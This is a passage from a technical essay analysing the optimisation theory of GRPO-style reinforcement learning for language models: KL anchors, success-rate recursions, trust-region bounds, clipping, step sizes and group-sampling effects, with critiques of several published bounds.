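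There can be others. In the example, the recursion has fixed points at about 0.453, at 0.967 and just below 1. Which of them attract nearby success rates depends on the slope of the recursion, which at a fixed point $p^*$ with negligible smoothing is

$$\frac{2p^*-1}{2\beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}.$$

If the slope at $p^*$ is between −1 and 1, the sequence converges to $p^*$ from any starting point close enough to it, though the result gives no bound on how close that must be. The slope is about −0.09 at 0.453, so errors shrink roughly tenfold per update. At 0.967 it is about 2.6, so nearby policies move away from that fixed point. A policy that gets above 0.967 converges to 1, and one that stays below it returns to 0.453.

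Small changes in $\beta$ can therefore have a large effect. From the same 10% start, the success rate with $\beta = 0.7$ rises to 0.929, then 0.966, then practically 1. With $\beta = 0.8$ it reaches 0.878 and then falls to about 0.58.

The final success rate depends on the starting model in an even stranger way, which is hard to see as desirable. At $\beta = 1$, a prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time ends near 100%, because its first update overshoots the watershed, while a prompt solved 10% of the time ends at 45%.

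Sometimes the sequence of success rates doesn't converge. Mroueh reports divergence for $\beta = 5$ and a reference success rate of 0.1%. Iterating the recursion with his smoothing constant gives success rates of 35%, 0.15%, 14% and 0.18%. All four are higher than 0.1%, so the guarantee of improvement over the reference holds, even though the rate drops from 35% to 0.15% and from 14% to 0.18%.

Mroueh also extends the result to policies that only approximate the exact ones. If the errors from each update, measured in total variation distance, add up to $\delta^*$ over all of training, the final success rate is within $2\delta^*$ of the fixed point. This is a strong assumption, since it requires the trained network to track the exact sequence indefinitely.

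### Moving the anchor

As in policy mirror descent, penalising distance from the previous policy makes each exact update improve on that policy. The recursion becomes

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{n-1}}{1-p_{n-1}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\, s_{n-1}}\right).$$

The factor is the same as before, but it now multiplies the previous policy's odds. The first update still gives a success rate of 0.757, because the previous policy is the reference at that point. The second gives 0.970 instead of 0.534, and the third gives more than 0.999. A larger $\beta$ makes the success rate rise more slowly, but no choice of $\beta$ can make it fall.

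For rewards of any kind, without division by the standard deviation, the whole path has a simple form. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give it as

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta}.$$

So $n$ updates with a moving anchor reach the same policy as one update from the reference with the penalty coefficient cut to $\beta/n$. In the toy case from earlier sections, five updates at $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one update at $\beta = 0.2$, with expected reward 0.920. Expected reward goes up at every update, but B ends up less likely than it was at the start.

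The formula also gives a rate. Let $q^*$ be the reference probability of all the highest-reward responses together. The maximum of the penalised objective with coefficient $\beta/n$ is $(\beta/n)\log Z$, and $Z$ is at least $q^* e^{n r_{\max}/\beta}$. Since expected reward is never less than the penalised objective,

$$r_{\max} - J(\pi_n) \leq \frac{\beta}{n}\log\frac{1}{q^*}.$$

After five updates in the toy case, this bounds the shortfall at 0.32. The true shortfall is 0.08.

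With a moving anchor, the KL penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference is fixed, the exact optimum must have $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq 1/\beta$, because otherwise the reference itself would score higher on the objective. With a moving anchor, this bound applies only to each step separately. In the 10% example, the fixed-reference policy ends at a KL divergence of 0.41 from the starting model. The moving-anchor policy reaches 2.10 after two updates and approaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the divergence of a policy that never answers wrongly. That limit depends on how rare correct responses were at the start, not on $\beta$. This is fine if the reward is exactly what the developer wants, but otherwise the penalty no longer protects against errors in the reward by keeping the policy near the starting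 model.

### Mean-only rewards and combined penalties

The version of Mroueh's paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning compares several forms of GRPO. Some subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, while others only subtract the mean. (*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO, a mean-only variant that also drops GRPO's normalisation by response length.) The penalty can be measured against the fixed reference, the previous policy, or both. Mroueh derives an explicit optimal policy and a recursion for each form, and uses these to determine when success should improve steadily and when it may stop improving.

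The recursions are easy to run for the 10% example. In the table, both KL terms in the combined penalty have a coefficient of 1.

| Normalisation | Penalty refers to | First three success rates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | Reference | 0.232, 0.232, 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Mean only | Previous policy | 0.232, 0.451, 0.691 | 1 |
| Mean only | Both | 0.155, 0.190, 0.210 | 0.232 |
| Mean and standard deviation | Reference | 0.757, 0.534, 0.452 | 0.453 |
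| Mean and standard deviation | Previous policy | 0.757, 0.970, over 0.999 | 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 0.370, 0.419, 0.438 | 0.453 |

Without the standard deviation, the fixed-reference update doesn't depend on the old policy, so the policy reaches its limit in one step and doesn't change after that.

With the combined penalty and mean-only rewards, each update moves the log odds of success a constant fraction of the remaining way to their limit. The success rate therefore rises at every update, and the policy still ends at the bounded distance that the fixed reference allows. The drawbacks are slower progress and a lower final success rate. If rewards are also divided by the standard deviation, improvement at every update is no longer guaranteed. The success rate in the last row of the table happens to rise steadily, but if the reference success rate is 0.1% and both coefficients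 are 5, the first update gives 2.3% and the second 0.9%.

### When gradient steps replace exact updates

An exact KL-penalised update always gives the highest-reward responses the largest weight, so their probability cannot fall below its reference value. Gradient ascent is different. In the simplest model of a policy, with one adjustable score (a logit) per response and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a gradient step on expected reward changes each score in proportion to

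$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big).$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ makes the scores of common responses change faster. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 0.6 and 1 and probabilities 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, so the average reward is 0.53. The score of the response with reward 0.6 rises at a rate of 0.056, but the score of the best response rises at only 0.024, so after rescaling the best response's probability falls. An exact update with $\beta = 1$ would have raised it from 0.05 to 0.078. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this drop at the reference policy, because the penalty's gradient is zero there.

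Huang and colleagues construct a single prompt for which the starting model gives the best responses a probability of at least one sixth. They prove that under gradient ascent with exact gradients, expected reward rises throughout the first phase of training while the probability of the best responses shrinks until it is exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the maximum reward. The training signal for those responses then nearly vanishes, and getting within $\epsilon$ of the maximum takes exponentially many steps. Sampling a handful of responses from the starting model and keeping the best would have found an optimal one. The result holds for every strength of KL penalty against the fixed starting model. A penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward is too weak to keep the best responses from becoming this unlikely.

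Their remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the target close and easy to reach, and the gains add up over rounds. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's GRPO recipes reset the reference, as does ProRL, a method for long training runs. ProRL's developers found that a penalty against a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss.

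The theorem for inexact rounds is weaker than the exact one in two ways. It bounds the final policy's shortfall after $T$ rounds at nearly the same rate as the exact theorem, but doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the last. It also guarantees only that, on most prompts, every policy along the way produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. With 100 rounds, this guarantee covers 79% of prompts.

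The theorem requires very precise updates. If the starting model needs six samples on average to find a best response, each of 100 rounds must end within a KL divergence of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of its exact target. This is a sufficient condition, and real training may behave well without it, but the theorem does not describe a normal GRPO run.

### Responses the starting model cannot produce

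An exact update multiplies a probability by some factor, so it cannot raise a probability of zero, even if the anchor moves. For a prompt with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0$, both recursions therefore stay at 0.

Read literally, the limit rarely applies, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some positive probability, however small. For a positive $p_{\text{ref}}$, the theory is far too optimistic, since a single exact GRPO update can turn a rare success into a near certainty. If exact updates described real training, reinforcement learning would greatly enlarge the set of problems that a model can solve in practice.

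Sampling is the obstacle. If a correct response has probability one in a million and the trainer draws groups of 16, only about one group in 62,500 contains a correct response. In all the others, every reward and advantage is 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that in standard training, the problems that most need new ways of reasoning supply no learning signal. In Mroueh's experiment on school mathematics, success on test questions that the reference model never solved barely changed during training.

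### Whether training widens the set of solvable problems

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a prompt with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Exact updates raise $p$ on every prompt that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so they must also raise pass@k on those prompts for every $k$.

Experiments show that training can lower the success rate on some prompts even as average accuracy rises. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models on several mathematics benchmarks before and after training. The trained models had higher average pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct) for small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. A lower average pass@k means that the success rate must have fallen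 on at least some prompts. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@100 drops from 99% to 50%.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that training mostly preserved, rather than enlarged, the set of questions on which a model gets at least one verified success within a fixed sampling budget. The finding held for logic puzzles, factual questions and code as well as mathematics. This is evidence against the objection that the pattern appears only in domains, such as mathematics, where the base models were already well trained.

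Another objection is that pass@$k$ counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and a large $k$ gives a model many chances to be lucky. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing has a pass@1000 of 63%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a response only if its reasoning is correct too, and by that count training helped at every $k$ tested. Part of the base models' advantage at large $k$ thus probably came from lucky answers. I would not treat this as a refutation, because the reward in such training checks the answer, and the theorems concern increases in the probability of a correct answer.

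The length of training may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. At first it mainly reinforces tokens that are already likely, which narrows the range of solutions. Once those probabilities have stabilised, the gradient can shift to initially unlikely tokens that lead to good answers, and the range may widen again. The paper also points to experiments in which training occasionally produced correct solutions that the base model had not found. These cases are consistent with the support limit, because the base model can give a solution nonzero probability and still not produce it in a few hundred samples.

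*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a curriculum can move the boundary even though standard training does not. The exact-update theory does not predict this, because in that theory each prompt improves independently and practice on an easy problem has no effect on a hard one. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so practice on easier problems can make a correct answer to a harder one common enough for the trainer to sample it, and the reward can then reinforce it.

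## Lower bounds for updates that stop short of the optimum

Developers never compute an exact update. They take one or a few gradient steps on a batch of responses and then sample a new batch, so theorems about the optimum don't cover the policy they end up with. A second family of guarantees applies to any new policy, however the optimiser found it. These guarantees all have the form

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{surrogate} - \text{penalty for distance from the old policy}.$$

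The surrogate approximates the gain and can be estimated from the old policy's samples. If the right-hand side is positive, the update has raised expected reward. But for language models, the penalty is usually far larger than the surrogate.

### The performance difference lemma

These bounds go back to an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let $V(s)$ be the expected reward if the old policy finishes a response that begins with the text $s$. Writing one more token changes this value, and the change is the token's advantage, $A_{\text{old}}(s_t, y_t)$. For language models, the performance difference lemma is

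$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t A_{\text{old}}(s_t, y_t)\right].$$

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the lemma with a telescoping sum. The token advantages along any response add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt alone, which is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. Averaging this identity over the new policy's responses gives the lemma.

The trainer can't use the lemma directly, because the lemma averages over text generated by the new policy and the samples come from the old one. The surrogate $L(\pi)$ avoids this problem by taking the text before each token from the old policy and only the token itself from the new one. It therefore doesn't account for how the new policy would change the preceding text.

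In 2015, Schulman and colleagues bounded the resulting error in their work on Trust Region Policy Optimization. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bound as

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \geq L(\pi) - \frac{2\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-step distributions in any situation. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Language-model training doesn't discount rewards, so $\gamma = 1$ and the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derive a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens, in which $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward:

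$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \geq L(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2.$$

Both bounds are zero if the policy doesn't move. For a small step, the surrogate changes in proportion to the step's size and the penalty in proportion to its square. So if the surrogate rises in some direction, a short enough step in that direction must improve the policy.

A two-token example illustrates the bound. Suppose a calculation must convert hours to minutes exactly once, and the model can do this at either of two steps. The old policy independently converts at each step with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 18% of the time. The table shows what happens when an update raises both probabilities to the same new value.

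| New probability of converting | Surrogate | True gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | −0.18 | −1.80 |

Converting more often at one step raises the success rate if the other step is unchanged. The surrogate adds the two improvements together, so it predicts a gain of 1.44 for a policy that always converts at both steps, even though that policy always fails. Maximising the guaranteed gain instead gives a conversion probability of 0.3 at each step, which raises the success rate to 42%.

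### Testing the bound for GRPO

Mroueh and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for GRPO. They treat the whole response as a single choice and assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the samples come from the current policy, the bound for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\geq\; L(\pi) - 2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $L(\pi)$ is now the expected GRPO advantage under the new policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the old policy's rewards, slightly enlarged by a smoothing constant.

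Their proof contains an identity that makes the bound unnecessary. The advantage is the reward minus $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$, divided by $\sigma$, so its average under the new policy is

$$L(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})}{\sigma}.$$

For one prompt and whole-response ratios, the gain in expected reward is exactly $\sigma$ times the surrogate. A positive surrogate therefore means that expected reward has risen, and there is no error for a penalty to account for.

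The bound is also too weak to detect the improvement, as a short calculation that the paper does not include shows. Write $g$ for the gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving a given amount of probability can't change expected reward by more than that amount, so the total variation distance is at least $g$. For an improving policy, the right-hand side of the bound is therefore at most

$$\frac{g}{\sigma} - 2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,g = -\frac{1-2\sigma}{\sigma}\,g.$$

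The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most $1/4$, so without smoothing $\sigma$ is at most $1/2$ and this expression is never positive. (The paper gives $1/4$ as the limit for $\sigma$, but it applies to the variance.) If the policy gets worse, the surrogate is also negative. So the right-hand side is never above zero, and leaving the policy unchanged maximises it. Smoothing barely changes this. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, the bound can guarantee at most about 1/25,000 of the true gain, and only for success rates very close to 50%.

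In the toy case, the exact update under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ raises expected reward by 0.168. The surrogate is 0.415 and the penalty is 0.548, so the bound guarantees only that expected reward falls by no more than about 0.13.

The factor of 2 in the penalty causes this problem. The factor comes from an inequality for rewards between −1 and 1, and it is unnecessary when rewards are non-negative. Without it, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.14 in the toy case, close to the true value. Mroueh and colleagues keep the factor and argue that maximising the surrogate minus the penalty improves the policy. They then replace the penalty with a limit on distance and call the two problems equivalent. But the best solution to the penalised problem is to leave the policy unchanged, so that problem can't justify a limit that lets the policy move.

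Their more general theorem covers samples from an older policy $\alpha$, and its right-hand side can't be positive either. With these samples, a positive surrogate doesn't guarantee improvement over the current policy, because it only means that the new policy beats $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ succeeds 50% of the time and the current policy 60%, a new policy that succeeds 55% of the time has a positive surrogate but is worse than the current one.

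The factor $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ in the theorem measures how much the surrogate overstates the gain. For 0/1 rewards, it is 1 at a success rate of 50%, about 2.3 at 10%, about 9 at 1% and about 31 at 0.1%. The values are the same when the failure rate, rather than the success rate, is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

Mroueh and colleagues use this factor to justify masking, which drops prompts whose sampled responses all have the same reward. In their GSM8K experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, masking made training more stable and raised the best test accuracy from 45% to 50%. I doubt that this confirms the bound. Such prompts contribute only their KL penalty, so masking them also weakens the overall penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which could explain the result just as well.

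*Buffer Matters* (2026) builds on a bound of the same type to train on a mixture of fresh and stored responses. It keeps fresh responses only for prompts where the group has both successes and failures. This keeps the factor finite, but a penalty of the size in Mroueh and colleagues' theorem still cancels the surrogate.

### Trading one prompt against another

When there are several prompts, each with its own $\sigma$, GRPO's average surrogate can rise while average reward falls. The earlier example involved large changes in the success rate, but this can also happen with arbitrarily small steps.

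A prompt with a success rate of 2% has $\sigma = 0.14$, and one with a success rate of 50% has $\sigma = 0.5$. A change to the network's parameters might raise the log odds of success on the harder prompt by $5h$ and lower them on the other by $h$, where $h$ is small. A success rate changes by $\sigma^2$ times the change in its log odds, so the harder prompt gains $0.098h$, the other loses $0.25h$, and average success falls. Dividing each change by $\sigma$ gives a gain of $0.70h$ and a loss of $0.50h$, so GRPO's surrogate rises and a gradient step favours the change.

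A limit on distance can't prevent this, because a shorter step still points in the wrong direction. Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation prevents it, because the surrogate then equals the gain on every prompt and therefore on average.

### How response length weakens the guarantee

The exact identity for one prompt requires the ratio of new to old probability for the whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. If each of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 60, so a few responses can dominate a batch. Common GRPO code therefore multiplies the advantage by each token's own ratio and adds up the results. This brings back the error from the two-token example.

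The proof by Qi and colleagues shows why the error can grow with the square of the response length. They replace the old policy's token choices with the new policy's one position at a time. The surrogate counts each replacement separately, so it leaves out the interaction between a change at one position and changes at later positions. A response of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions, and each pair contributes at most $4\xi D_{\max}^2$ to the error.

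We can work out how small a step has to be before the bound is of any use. The surrogate is at most $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the right-hand side can be positive only if

$$D_{\max} < \frac{1}{T-1}.$$

For a response of 4,096 tokens, no next-token distribution may shift by more than 0.00024 in total variation, in any context.

Qi and colleagues also prove a second bound with the penalty $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response. They recommend it for long responses because it avoids the $T^2$. However, the surrogate is at most $2\xi\bar D$, half the penalty, so the lower bound is never positive. Like the GRPO bound, it can limit how much the reward might fall, but it can't prove that the reward improves.

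*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the growth with length, mainly by using the fact that KL divergence adds up along a response. If each token contributes at most $\delta$, the KL divergence between the two policies' texts after $t$ tokens is at most $t\delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the shift in the text is at most $\sqrt{t\delta/2}$, which grows with $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$. Another bound in the paper uses the divergence between whole responses, which can be much smaller than the worst case for each token suggests.

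The table gives their limits on the surrogate's error for 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, when the maximum reward is 1.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With total variation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| Using Pinsker's inequality on the text so far | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Using the divergence between whole responses | $T$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

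Li, Liu and colleagues describe the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses. The error limit of 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677, but still far larger than the gain. In this example, the total variation distance between the policies' whole responses is 0.05, so the true gain can't exceed 0.05. The surrogate would have to be more than 80 times the true gain to exceed the error limit.

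The guarantee also requires the limit $\delta$ to hold in every context that the policies can reach. Li, Liu and colleagues' training method discards any sampled response in which some token exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the condition, since there would be nothing to discard if it held, and the guarantee doesn't apply if it fails. They suggest keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%, but even one rejected response shows that the condition fails. In their experiments, the method kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the table.

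### What clipping limits

Most language-model training limits the distance between the new and old policies by clipping, which GRPO inherits from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Clipping acts on the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one. If the token has a positive advantage, its term in the objective stops growing once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio further below $1-\epsilon$ no longer increases the term.

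Clipping only removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further outside the clipping range. The ratio can still move further out, because updates from other tokens change the same network. Clipping also applies only to tokens in the batch, whereas the theorem requires a limit for every context.

Even for a sampled token, the ratio is a poor measure of distance. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the average of $|\text{ratio} - 1|$ under the old policy, but clipping uses the value for only one sampled token. In an example from Qi and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so clipping blocks it, although it has gained less than 0.01 of probability. A common token whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although 0.19 of the probability has moved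 to other tokens.

Even if clipping did keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could still reach 0.1 per token, about 400 times the maximum that the $T^2$ bound allows at 4,096 tokens.

One case escapes clipping altogether. When a token has a negative advantage and a very large ratio, the objective keeps pushing its probability down at full strength. This makes sense if the new policy has learned to overuse a bad token. But Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the ratio can also be large because of the numerical mismatch between inference and training software. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts the model uses. If a token's probability is 0.001 in one program and 0.9 in the other, the ratio is 900 and the update is enormous. (The paper has these two probabilities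 the wrong way round, which would make the ratio close to zero.)

According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token's ratio separately, while those of Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, which clips one shared ratio for the whole response.

### Limiting the divergence directly

Several methods from 2026 replace the ratio test with a measure of divergence. Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but blocks an update when the next-token distribution has moved too far and the update would push it further. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this version as limiting the absolute change in probability, whereas PPO limits the relative change.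 In the example above, the rare token passes this test and the common one can fail it.

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach 100% accuracy in training. Methods with no limit on distance eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. DPPO also collapsed when they measured distance from recomputed probabilities for the old policy instead of the probabilities used to generate the samples. This fits the theory, since the bound uses distance from the policy that generated the data.

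They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, which had cut a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking only these updates stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. A threshold of 0.5 is thousands of times larger than the $T^2$ bound allows for responses near the experiment's maximum length of 8,000 tokens. The experiment supports limiting divergence, but the theorem can't explain why such a loose limit works.

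Like clipping, DPPO blocks the incentive to move the policy further but doesn't enforce a limit on how far it moves. Its estimates of the divergence are also lower bounds, so they can miss changes among tokens that the old policy didn't sample.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the divergence test but vary the threshold along the response. A change to an early token affects all the text after it, and in their bound the weight of a change at position $t$ is proportional to $T-t$. Their method, CPPO, therefore sets a lower threshold for early tokens. It also limits the average divergence over the text so far. If this average limit is half the limit for single tokens, the penalty in the bound is halved. This is a small gain at several thousand tokens, because the penalty still grows with $T(T-1)$. However, in their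 comparisons across model sizes, CPPO had the best average scores on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

Li, Wu and colleagues take a different route with EPIC and correct the surrogate itself. They weight each token's advantage by the ratio for all the text up to and including that token. The surrogate then equals the true gain, by the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{1:t})}\, A_{\text{old}}(s_t, y_t)\right].$$

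Their improvement theorem subtracts a KL penalty from this and holds for a penalty of any size, including zero. As with GRPO on a single prompt, the penalty only keeps the update small and doesn't compensate for any error.

The theorem doesn't cover the working algorithm, EPIC, which departs from the identity. The advantage of each token is unknown, so EPIC gives every token the response's group advantage, and the sum no longer equals the gain. To keep the ratios from growing too large, it also replaces the ratio after $t$ tokens with its $t$-th root and then clips it. In training on outdated samples, EPIC still beat GSPO by 6.5 percentage points on mathematics tests with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

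### How large a step can be

All these bounds depend on the distance between probability distributions, but a developer sets a learning rate, which controls how far the network's parameters move. Suk and Duan's *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* gives conditions on the step size for 0/1 rewards.

Their analysis starts from the gradient of each response's log probability with respect to the parameters. They average this gradient over correct responses and over wrong ones, and call the difference the gradient gap. It points in the same direction as the gradient of the success rate. The alignment $\Delta$ of an update is the inner product of its direction with the gap. For a step of size $\eta$ that is not too large, the log odds of success change by at least

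$$\Delta\,\eta - (S + 8B^2)\,\eta^2,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the log-probability gradients and $S$ limits how fast they change as the parameters move. This has the same shape as the trust-region bound, with a linear gain and a quadratic penalty. If $\eta$ is at most $\Delta/2(S+8B^2)$, the penalty uses up no more than half of the gain, so every step raises the log odds by at least $\Delta\eta/2$. If the alignment also stays above some positive level, the failure rate falls exponentially with a suitable constant step size.

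Suk and Duan describe the threshold as sharp, with convergence below it and collapse above it. They prove convergence for every problem that meets the assumptions, but show collapse only in a constructed example. The example has one correct and two wrong responses, and its success rate falls to zero even though every update has positive alignment. Each step moves away from the more common wrong response but overshoots, so the other wrong response becomes more common, and the next step reverses the move. Each step also has a small component that lowers the score of the correct response.

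The updates in this example are almost perpendicular to the gradient. The angle, calculated from the paper's formulas, is at least 86 degrees. With only one correct and one wrong response, each with its own adjustable score, a step of any size along the gradient raises the success rate. A step above the threshold is therefore risky on some problems but harmless on others.

When they analyse responses token by token, the permitted step becomes roughly proportional to

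$$\Delta\,\frac{1-p}{T},$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $T$ is now a typical response length. Doubling the length halves the permitted step. GRPO makes this adjustment automatically because it divides by response length, but the mean-only variant Dr. GRPO does not.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the opposite effect at high success rates. GRPO's effective step is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks more slowly than $1-p$ as the model improves. Relative to the permitted step, it is three times as large at a success rate of 90% as at 50%, and ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training often stalls below 100%. Their theorem doesn't prove this explanation, since a step above the limit isn't necessarily harmful. The full condition also permits any step below a fixed size that doesn't depend on $p$, and GRPO's shrinking step would eventually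 fall below that size.

In three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, accuracy rose with the total alignment accumulated during training, much as the formula for the log odds predicts. This supports the formula more than the threshold, because testing the threshold would require raising the step size until training fails.

The theorem extends to many prompts by treating the prompt as the first part of the response. The alignment is then with the gradient of the average success rate, which GRPO doesn't follow exactly because it divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt. Suk and Duan therefore assume the trainer filters out very easy and very hard prompts, so that the remaining success rates are comparable. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, so a step that meets the condition can lower the success rate on individual prompts.

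## Finite samples and shared parameters

Theorems about exact updates assume an average over infinitely many responses to a prompt and a policy that can be any probability distribution. Neither assumption holds in training. In their f-GRPO experiments, for example, Haldar and colleagues draw four responses per prompt and train a network whose parameters affect every response.

### Groups with no signal

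A group whose responses all get the same reward has zero advantages and so carries no signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, success rate $p$ and groups of $G$ responses, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For the other groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for GRPO's update. The update is the average gradient of the log probability over the group's correct responses, minus the same average over its wrong ones, all multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when half the responses are correct.

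In the table, signal means the average size of the update as a share of its value in an infinite group.

| Success rate | No signal, groups of 4 | No signal, groups of 8 | Signal, groups of 4 | Signal, groups of 8 | Group size for 95% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 37% | 54% | 69 |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 51% | 70% | 36 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 81% | 93% | 11 |

Bay and Yearick applied the first formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. Small prompt sets may make such groups more common, because training repeats each prompt until all its responses get the same score. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper attributes the failure to groups whose responses all scored the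 same, though it did not count them.

Group size can change the size of the average update on a prompt, but the update still points along the gradient of the success rate, because the number of correct responses in a group affects only the multiplier. If each response has its own adjustable score, a small step on any single group with both right and wrong responses raises the success rate.

However, groups that carry a signal are unrepresentative. At a success rate of 5%, the average success rate within mixed groups of four is 27%, because each contains at least one correct response. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct response in such a group gets an advantage of at most 0.75, although its true advantage is 0.95. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that mixed groups underestimate the advantage of correct responses on average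 whenever the success rate is below one half. They conclude that group-relative methods learn too little from hard prompts.

That conclusion doesn't follow, at least for advantages that only subtract the mean. Correct responses are also far more common in mixed groups than in the policy's overall output, which more than makes up for their low advantages. In the example, the average update from a mixed group is about four times the true gradient. Unanimous groups contribute zero, which brings the overall average down to three quarters of the true gradient. A trainer that discards unanimous groups and samples replacements therefore puts extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts. Yang and colleagues improved results on five mathematics benchmarks by reweighting advantages by estimated difficulty, but extra weight on hard prompts might help whether or not it corrects a bias.

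### Good responses in better groups

With graded rewards, a good response can get a negative advantage if its group's mean reward is higher than its own. In the toy case, B's reward of 0.6 is above the policy's average of 0.38, and its advantage in an infinite group is 0.54. In the group B, B, C, C, the mean is 0.8 and B's advantage is −1. With one adjustable score per response, a small step on this group lowers B's probability. It also slightly raises A's probability, because A was not in the group and so received no penalty.

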